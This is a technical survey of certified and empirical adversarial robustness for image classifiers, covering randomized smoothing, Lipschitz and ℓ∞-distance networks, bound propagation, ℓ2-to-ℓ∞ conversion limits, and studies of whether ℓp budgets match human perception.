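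| Method | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1.0 | ℓ2, 2.0 | ℓ2, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Horváth and colleagues | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each row combines scores from more than one classifier, because researchers report the score from the best noise level at each radius. The classifier that scores 71.1% uses σ = 0.25 and certifies no images at a radius of 1. The one that certifies 13.1% of images at a radius of 3 uses σ = 1 and classifies only 60.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 82.8% for the first.

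The lead at 0.5 is also uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. Their rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method, with a smaller classifier, certified 62% without fine-tuning and 68% with it. The lead at a radius of 3, 29% against 22% for the fine-tuned rerun, is no more certain with so few images.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 43% for Cohen and colleagues to 65.5% for Carlini and colleagues, who used a fine-tuned classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% at that radius, but at a radius of 1 they reached 46.6%, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer classifies 86% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 0.5. The 20-point gap between that and the best certified accuracy comes partly from differences between the networks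 and partly from images that are safe but that nobody can prove safe.

### Errors, abstentions and cost

Randomized smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the noisy copies may have been unrepresentative. When Cohen and colleagues corrected their certified accuracies for this error rate, the change was negligible.

The certificate rules out a change to a wrong label, but it doesn't ensure that the system will answer, which is a bigger gap. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies to certify an image but far fewer for everyday predictions. Their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius R, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the vote close to a tie, and the system then abstains most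 of the time.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a 2019 graphics card, though a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on a much faster card, so the 100,000 copies of a single small image take two minutes. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) reviewed the refinements to smoothing in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* and found that most add computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is an exception. It approximates the network as linear near the image and calculates much of the effect of the noise instead of sampling it, which makes certification almost ten times faster.

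Finally, a certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside its ball. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves its content unchanged, but it changes pixel values greatly at sharp edges, so the ℓ2 length of the change is usually far above 0.5.

### Networks that cannot stretch a perturbation

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two approaches as the current leaders for ℓ2 certificates: smoothing, and networks with a known Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if a perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ never changes its output by more than L‖δ‖₂. For a two-class network that returns a single score s(x) and decides by its sign, the label cannot change until the score has moved by |s(x)|, so the certified radius is

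|s(x)| / L

With several classes, let L apply to the whole list of scores. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2 · L‖δ‖₂, because one may rise while the other falls. The certified radius is then

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

If L = 1, a lead of 0.71 gives a radius of 0.5. Randomized smoothing fits the same pattern. As a function of the image, Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ and is zero when the vote is tied, so dividing it by this constant gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

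*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this research, points out that almost every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but that nobody knows its value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit that is usually far too high. Szegedy and colleagues' limits for the layers of AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so even a lead of 10 between the top two scores would certify a radius of only 0.000009. The product is so high because it assumes that each layer receives its input in exactly the direction it magnifies most.

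Researchers therefore build networks for which the product is accurate. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so a stack of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines orthogonal matrices with three other operations that never lengthen a perturbation: shifting values to neighbouring positions, taking absolute values, and pooling by ℓ2 norm. It uses shifts in place of ordinary convolutions because, as the paper proves, a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. Earlier methods used much of their computation to keep the matrices orthogonal. *LipNeXt* updates them with less computation, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

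The usual radius in this line of work is an ℓ2 length of 36/255, or 0.14, though it is written like an ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over all the values in an image, changes each one by 0.65 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on ImageNet.

| Data | Unaltered images | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | Best earlier Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
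| CIFAR-10 with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |

These certificates need one pass through the network and no sampling, so they involve no failure probability or abstention, but they are weaker than smoothing at larger radii. The best CIFAR-10 network certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), while Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues certify 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network but far below the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues reached with smoothing. A network that can't magnify differences between images can't turn a small difference into a large lead for one class over the others, which probably also explains the low accuracy on unaltered photographs.

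These proofs also have a gap, because they assume exact arithmetic and computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the ball. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor.

### An ℓ2 certificate against an ℓ∞ attacker

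The certificate and the attacker can use different norms, as in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026). Two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, read a text description of a network connection and decide whether it is normal or some type of attack. An intruder controls some of the features in the description, such as packet sizes, but not others, such as the server's replies. The paper assumes the intruder can change each controllable feature by up to 0.05 after rescaling, which is an ℓ∞ budget, whereas smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius.

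If k features are controllable, the largest allowed change has an ℓ2 length of 0.05√k, so a certificate covers the intruder only if its radius is at least that long. Li adds noise to the controllable features alone, which keeps k between 14 and 27. The table gives certified accuracy for LLaMA3 first and Qwen3 second:

| Dataset | k | ℓ2 radius needed | Certified at ℓ2 0.05 | Certified at the radius needed |
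|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 76.2%, 67.5% | 69.4%, 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 81.7%, 100% | 65.0%, 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.260 | 75.6%, 69.0% | 65.5%, 64.9% |

An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.010 to 0.013 here, so treating the ℓ2 figures at 0.05 as protection against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 would overstate the result by up to 17 points. Li states this mismatch and reports both sets of figures.

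The models also needed fine-tuning on noisy examples. Without it, certified accuracy at 0.05 on the first two datasets was between 14% and 57%, and RT-IoT2022 needed twice as many noisy examples as the others. Restricting the noise to controllable features helped less consistently. Compared with using noise in every feature for both training and certification, it gained 19 and 4 points on CIC-IDS-2018 but lost 17 points for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021.

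The conversion is practical because k is small. Each noisy copy requires a run of a language model, so Li uses only 200 copies per connection, which limits the certified radius to 0.456 at σ = 0.25. This radius covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on at most 83 features. It can't cover the next budget in the threat model, 0.15, even on the dataset with 14 controllable features, which would require a radius of 0.56. Raising σ to 1 would increase the limit to about 1,300 features at a budget of 0.05, still less than half the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

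## Why are ℓ∞ certificates harder to obtain for large inputs?

An ℓ2 certificate can be converted into an ℓ∞ one by dividing its radius by the square root of the number of input values the attacker controls. For Li's intrusion detector, the divisor was at most √27 because the intruder controlled at most 27 features. In a photograph the attacker controls all d pixel values, so the divisor is √d. To certify an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 this way, randomized smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. The best smoothed ImageNet classifiers certify fewer than 30% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

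Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees in other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that no choice of noise removes the √d factor for ℓ∞.

### Why noise loses to an ℓ∞ attacker

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the shortest proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume that the noise on each pixel value is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. A certificate that uses only the vote share p must hold for every base classifier with that share, so a single bad classifier is enough to limit it. One such classifier adds up all the pixel values and outputs "pig" if the sum is no more than s above the original image's total, and "airliner" otherwise.

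1. Let S be the sum of the noise over all d pixel values. Its variance is dσ², so its typical size is σ√d.
2. Choose s so that the classifier answers "pig" on a share p of the noisy copies. S then exceeds s with probability 1 − p. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives 1 − p ≤ dσ²/(2s²), so s is at most σ√d / √(2(1 − p)).
3. The attacker raises every pixel value by ε, which raises the total by εd. Once εd exceeds s, most of the noisy copies become "airliner".
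4. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed s/d, which gives

ℓ∞ radius ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p))

Summed over d dimensions, the attack grows in proportion to d but the noise only in proportion to √d, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers. For p = 0.99, the certified radius can be at most 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d, so another noise distribution could at best about triple the radius, whatever the size of the image.

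Giving the noise the same shape as the attacker's cube makes the certificate much weaker. If the noise is uniform between −b and b, Kumar and colleagues prove that the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, even if the vote is unanimous. Shifting a cube slightly along all d axes leaves very little overlap with the original cube, so a classifier can easily tell the noisy copies of the two inputs apart.

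Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. Their theorem covers every ℓp norm with p above 2. (The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p, and it approaches ℓ∞ as p grows.) Suppose that a lead of more than g in the vote must guarantee a radius of ε for every base classifier. Then at least 99% of the pixel values need noise with a variance of order

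ε² · d^(1−2/p) · (1 − g)/g²

The exponent of d is 0 at p = 2 and 1 at p = ∞, so in the ℓ∞ case the standard deviation has to grow like √d. The proof uses the fact that such a guarantee makes the noise hard to distinguish from a copy of itself shifted by any allowed perturbation. The noise must therefore spread out, in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, over a distance comparable to the longest such shifts, whose ℓ2 length is about ε√d.

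Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also let the noise distribution vary from one image to the next. They call a smoothing scheme useful if a sufficiently large majority remains a majority under every perturbation up to ε, and some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm. For ℓ∞, no useful scheme that relies only on the vote share has an ε above order 1/√d, and Gaussian noise attains that order.

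They also worked out which shape of noise suits each norm. A cube is best against ℓ1 attacks, and uniform noise, which has that shape, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 4 from 14% to 25%. The best shape against ℓ∞ attacks is a many-sided solid that is hard to sample from, but a sphere approximates it well, which is another reason why Gaussian noise, which is spherical, is hard to improve on.

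### How much noise does 8/255 take?

The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, where 1 is the full range from black to white.

| Noise needed for ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 84% of the vote | 1.7 | 12 |
| Gaussian, 99% of the vote | 0.75 | 5.2 |
| Lower limit for any independent noise, 99% of the vote | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Lower limit for uniform noise, any vote | 28 | 1,360 |

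The first row is ε√d, because Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The third row uses Kumar and colleagues' limit. Blum and colleagues did not try to find good constants, and with theirs a 99% vote requires noise of only 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. Their theorem is therefore much more useful for showing how the noise grows with d than for estimating how large it is for a given image.

Larger photographs tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Averaging 28-by-28 blocks turns a 224-by-224 photograph into an 8-by-8 thumbnail and reduces noise of 12.2 to 0.43. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks of a CIFAR-10 image gives a thumbnail of the same size and also reduces noise of 1.74 to 0.43, so the same picture is equally hard to make out at either resolution. Blum and colleagues' conclusion that noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in a large image and leave a trivial classifier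 is therefore too strong for photographs.

Their experiment fits this. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised the noise in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy curves looked very similar at all three sizes.

Yang and colleagues' second condition is also stricter in ℓ∞ than a photograph classifier needs. A useful scheme has to keep two images distinguishable even if they differ in a single pixel value, black in one and white in the other, because their ℓ∞ distance is 1. Two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are much easier to separate. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε√d, where ε = 8/255, an ideal observer who knew both photographs would confuse their noisy copies about once in a million tries, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

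Recognising a new photograph is harder than telling two known ones apart, and it often depends on fine detail, which the noise wipes out. A larger image therefore gains little from its extra resolution under an ℓ∞ certificate of this size, even though the theorems don't rule out classifying it.

### Using more than the vote

All three limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with a given vote. A certificate that uses more information about the actual classifier could be larger. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) that uses many statistics of the classifier's outputs, but it is about 100 times slower than methods that use only the vote. They also note that their theorem covers two classes and might not apply to a method designed for many.

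*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) constructs cone-shaped decision boundaries for which the usual certificate, with uniform noise inside a ball, becomes useless as d grows. Nearly all the votes would stay the same under the worst attack, but the certificate can guarantee almost none of them, because the vote alone doesn't show that the boundary is curved.

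Their remedy is to compute the certificate using several noise distributions but still make predictions with only one, which does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They also tested whether this could enlarge certificates on real data, using CIFAR-10 networks and two noise balls of slightly different radius. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the correct label won a larger share of the vote under the larger ball. That cannot happen where the single-noise certificate is exact, so many certificates are smaller than they need to be.

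With enough noise distributions, the certificate comes arbitrarily close to the true worst case. However, the number of distributions the general proof needs grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Prior knowledge about the decision boundary would reduce this number. The analysis is for ℓ2 attacks.

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the image first. Averaging blocks of pixels does this without increasing the largest change, but it has no advantage over adding noise to the full image. A perturbation of 8/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph is still at most 8/255 on its 32-by-32 thumbnail, so noise of 1.74 on the thumbnail is enough. Adding noise of 12.2 to the photograph and then averaging gives the same noisy thumbnail. A reduction would help only if it kept the information that identifies the class in fewer values than averaging does, without magnifying the attack.

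More recent gains in smoothing have mostly come from elsewhere. For example, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) improved the base classifier and kept the usual formula for the radius. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) still describes smoothing as most effective in ℓ2 and, like most researchers who specialise in ℓ∞ certificates, uses deterministic methods instead.

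### Following intervals through a network

An ℓ∞ budget is already a list of intervals, one for each pixel value. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. If a unit has weights wᵢ and its i-th input can move by rᵢ in either direction, the unit's weighted sum can move by at most Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ.

Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The attacker can then choose x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Let the network compute

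h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.58

and answer "pig" if the score is positive. The unaltered image scores 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.58 = 0.22.

IBP bounds h₁ between 0.7 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The lowest score these bounds allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.58 = −0.18, so IBP cannot certify the image. But no single input produces that score, because h₁ is 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is 0.3 only if x₁ is 0.6. IBP includes this impossible combination because it bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same pixel.

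A linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by replacing the ReLU with straight lines. For z between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(z) is never above 0.75z + 0.075. Substituting this for h₂ gives

score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.655 ≥ −0.03

which is much closer but still negative. Branch and bound then splits the problem at the ReLU that could be either on or off. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.02. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.12. Both cases are positive, so the image is safe.

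A network with n undecided ReLUs can have 2^n cases to check. Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest instances. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is fast, but its intervals widen quickly. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and random weights of typical size 1/√1000, each output interval is about 25 times as wide as the input intervals.

Researchers therefore train networks so that the bounds stay tight. The simplest approach minimises the loss at the worst scores IBP allows. Training with tighter relaxations produces worse networks than training with IBP, apparently because their bounds change less smoothly as the weights change. Newer methods mix the IBP loss, which overestimates the damage an attacker can do, with the loss on adversarial examples, which underestimates it. After training, these methods use branch and bound to check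 the network's robustness on each image.

De Palma adds a teacher, an ordinary adversarially trained network whose internal values the new network learns to imitate. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) have the new network imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead.

### Networks built for ℓ∞

An ordinary unit adds up the changes to all its inputs, which is what lets an ℓ∞ attacker gain strength with dimension. A unit in an ℓ∞-distance network instead stores a list of values w and outputs the largest difference between its input and that list:

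maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

With stored values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, an input of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 gives absolute differences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the unit outputs the largest, 0.5, plus b. If no input value changes by more than ε, no difference changes by more than ε, so the largest difference doesn't either. The same bound holds after any number of layers and for any number of input values. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore half the gap between the top two scores, with no factor of √d, and computing it takes one pass through the network.

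These networks are hard to train because each unit responds to only one of its inputs at a time. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), relaxes this restriction by sorting the differences by size and taking a weighted sum of them. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the output still can't move by more than ε. The CIFAR-10 version has six fully connected layers and no convolutions.

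### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞

The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, followed by certified accuracy, for networks trained at each budget.

| Method | Unaltered, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| De Palma | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
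| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, newer training methods improve on IBP by about 9 points. At 8/255 they add almost nothing, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at that radius. SortNet does better, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* reports that generated training images raise its certified accuracy to 41.8%.

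Differences of less than a point between methods mean little because, as De Palma notes, researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the same images they report results for. The ranking may also have changed, because *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports further gains on CIFAR-10.

Melis and colleagues compared their networks with the teachers, which have the same seven-layer design:

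| Budget | Network | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certifiable network | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certifiable network | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The teachers are harder to fool, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tried 500 images with similar teachers and certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255. For the certifiable networks, certified accuracy is within about 3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, and within 1 point at 8/255, so better verifiers could add very little to their certified accuracy. The main loss comes from training a network that a verifier can handle, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points at 8/255.

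The gap to the best networks of any design is much larger. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached an attack-based robust accuracy of 66.1% at 8/255, and Wu and colleagues have since raised it to 75.0%. Over roughly the same period, the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from 35.0% to 35.8%.

These methods have had little success on larger images. De Palma shrank ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, classified 28.6% of the unaltered images correctly, and certified 14.1% at a radius of 1/255. SortNet certified 9.5%. De Palma's verifier would take about two weeks to check all 50,000 test images on one graphics card.

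Smoothing does better here, even though its ℓ2 radius must be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius. On a full-size ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 implies an ℓ∞ radius of 1.3/255. Certified accuracy at that radius ranges from 19% for Cohen and colleagues to 40% for Hedayatnia and colleagues.

The same conversion works on CIFAR-10, where Blum and colleagues used it in 2020 to certify 62.6% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which implies at least 65.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. That is slightly above the best deterministic result in the table.

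These comparisons favour smoothing, which can use much larger networks and whose certificates each have a small chance of being wrong. They also cover only very small budgets. Certifying the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest radius at which these groups report ImageNet results.

### Certificates for several norms at once

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in the others, but often with a very small radius. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the entire perturbation into one pixel value.

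A converted ℓ2 certificate may greatly understate a network's ℓ∞ robustness. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested a network built for ℓ2 certificates against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The network classified 68.8% of images correctly under attack at 2/255, but its certified accuracy was only 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which converts to just under 2/255 in ℓ∞. About a quarter of the images therefore withstood the attack without being certified. At 8/255, the network's accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%, well below the certified accuracy of networks trained for that perturbation size.

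Croce and Hein found a better way to combine guarantees for different norms in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is safe against ℓ1 perturbations up to 12 and ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255. Those two facts alone guarantee safety against ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.22. A perturbation of about that length can slightly exceed both limits by changing one pixel value by just over 8/255 and all the others by about one grey level.

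A flat decision boundary, however, can't pass between the two sets. If it leaves both the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ cube on one side, it also leaves every weighted average of their points on that side. These averages form the convex hull of the two sets. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of about 0.61, which is nearly three times 0.22 and matches the figure that the formula for linear classifiers gave at these budgets. The hull also contains a ball of useful size for every other ℓp norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

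A ReLU network is linear within each of many flat-edged regions, so its decision boundary is flat within each region but not overall. The certificate holds if all the edges of an image's region, and the decision boundary within it, lie outside both the ball and the cube. Croce and Hein therefore train networks to push these edges and boundaries away from the training images in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. This requirement is demanding because an edge close to an image limits the certificate even if crossing it would not change the label.

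## Do ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets match what people can see?

Robust accuracy and certificates both rest on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged. But norms match human vision poorly, since people don't notice some changes with a large norm, and some changes with a small norm alter what the picture shows. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes both points and adds that no single ℓp norm explains every aspect of how people judge similarity.

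People overlook a one-pixel shift, but it can be a large change in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and ℓ2 certificates usually fail to cover it. Take a 32-by-32 colour image with a black left half and a white right half. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes all 32 × 3 = 96 values in one column from one extreme to the other. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 norm is √96 ≈ 9.8, about twenty times the usual budget. The distances can also be large for photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two 32-by-32 photographs that fooled a network after a slight rotation and shift. The altered versions differ from the originals by at least 15.8 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞.

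### Small changes that alter the picture

ℓ2 has trouble telling harmless noise from a change of class. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow lists pairs of MNIST digits that lie unusually close together. A 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Noise that moves every pixel by 0.3 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, yet the digit stays readable. An ℓ2 ball big enough to include this noise therefore also includes a real digit of another class. In ℓ∞ the noise has a size of 0.3 and the two digits are 0.996 apart, which is Goodfellow's reason for preferring ℓ∞. Tanay and Griffin called ℓ∞ a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because people also notice how many pixels have changed.

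Sharif and colleagues tested whether people see the same thing in two images that are close in a norm. They recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each participant labelled 25 small images from one of three groups: unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images altered to mislead both people and networks. The images in the last group stayed within budgets from earlier papers. In the ℓ0 study, when the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in MNIST digits, people gave the original label only 3% of the time. This shows that a change within a budget can alter what people see, but it does not show that ordinary attacks, which are aimed only at networks, produce such images.

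*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) objects that people can notice changes to a normal-sized picture that are much too small to make them label it differently. Labelling thumbnails is therefore a crude test of whether people can see a change, but it is the right test for robust accuracy, which depends on the label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this kind of failure can make a robust network wrong. They looked for perturbations that change the true label but not the network's prediction. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes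 within the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Attack on MNIST digits | People agreed on a new digit |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Images that people read as different digits can be much closer in ℓ∞ than those in the MNIST training set. Yang and colleagues found that training images of different digits are at least 0.74 apart, which seemed to leave room for a budget of 0.3, but they measured only digits in the dataset, and people can read many others.

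Robust training made networks worse at recognising the new digits. On the images that people relabelled at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never agreed with them. A network with a proved accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4 also did poorly. It kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples at that budget, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the changed image shows something else.

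Tramèr and colleagues think a network can become this insensitive and still do well on ordinary test digits because datasets contain features that are too robust. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but the robust networks' labels still matched people's less often than an undefended network's did.

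No choice of ε prevents both kinds of error when some harmless alteration of a photograph lies farther from it than the nearest image of another class. A network that is robust only up to the distance of that image may misclassify the harmless alteration, while a network that is robust beyond it must mislabel the image of the other class, because it gives that image the same label as the photograph. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify every image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

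These MNIST budgets are about ten times 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood such large changes. Their examples for photographs also exceed the usual budgets. In one, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. That norm is about six times the ImageNet budget of 3.0. Tramèr and colleagues also cite other researchers who made a cat look like a shower curtain print at ℓ∞ 16/255, and say that Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 at 25/255.

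### Do attacks on networks affect people?

Even at smaller budgets, perturbations made for networks have some influence on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first had 38 people briefly view photographs perturbed with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 and choose between the true class and the class the attack targeted. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down, which preserves its norm but largely destroys its effect on networks. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation the right way up.

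Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the strictest version, both pictures were adversarial examples aimed at different wrong classes, so people could not succeed by picking the noisier one. In all three experiments, people chose the image that the networks scored higher for that class more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. This bias grew with the budget.

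A bias of this size in a forced choice is much weaker than a change of label. Someone who finds one photograph of a vase slightly more cat-like than another still sees a vase, while the network labels it a cat. The effect also seems to depend on the method. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed weakly on several other kinds of adversarial image, and that this agreement dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers.

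### A ceiling near 90%

Nobody has made a CIFAR-10 network much more than 75% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much of the remaining gap larger networks and more data could close. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

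loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither affects E. The formula predicted the loss well for two image generators that the group had left out of the fit.

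The fit implied that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat that record holder, which had 267 million, by about a point. A larger run on 500 million images reached 73.71%.

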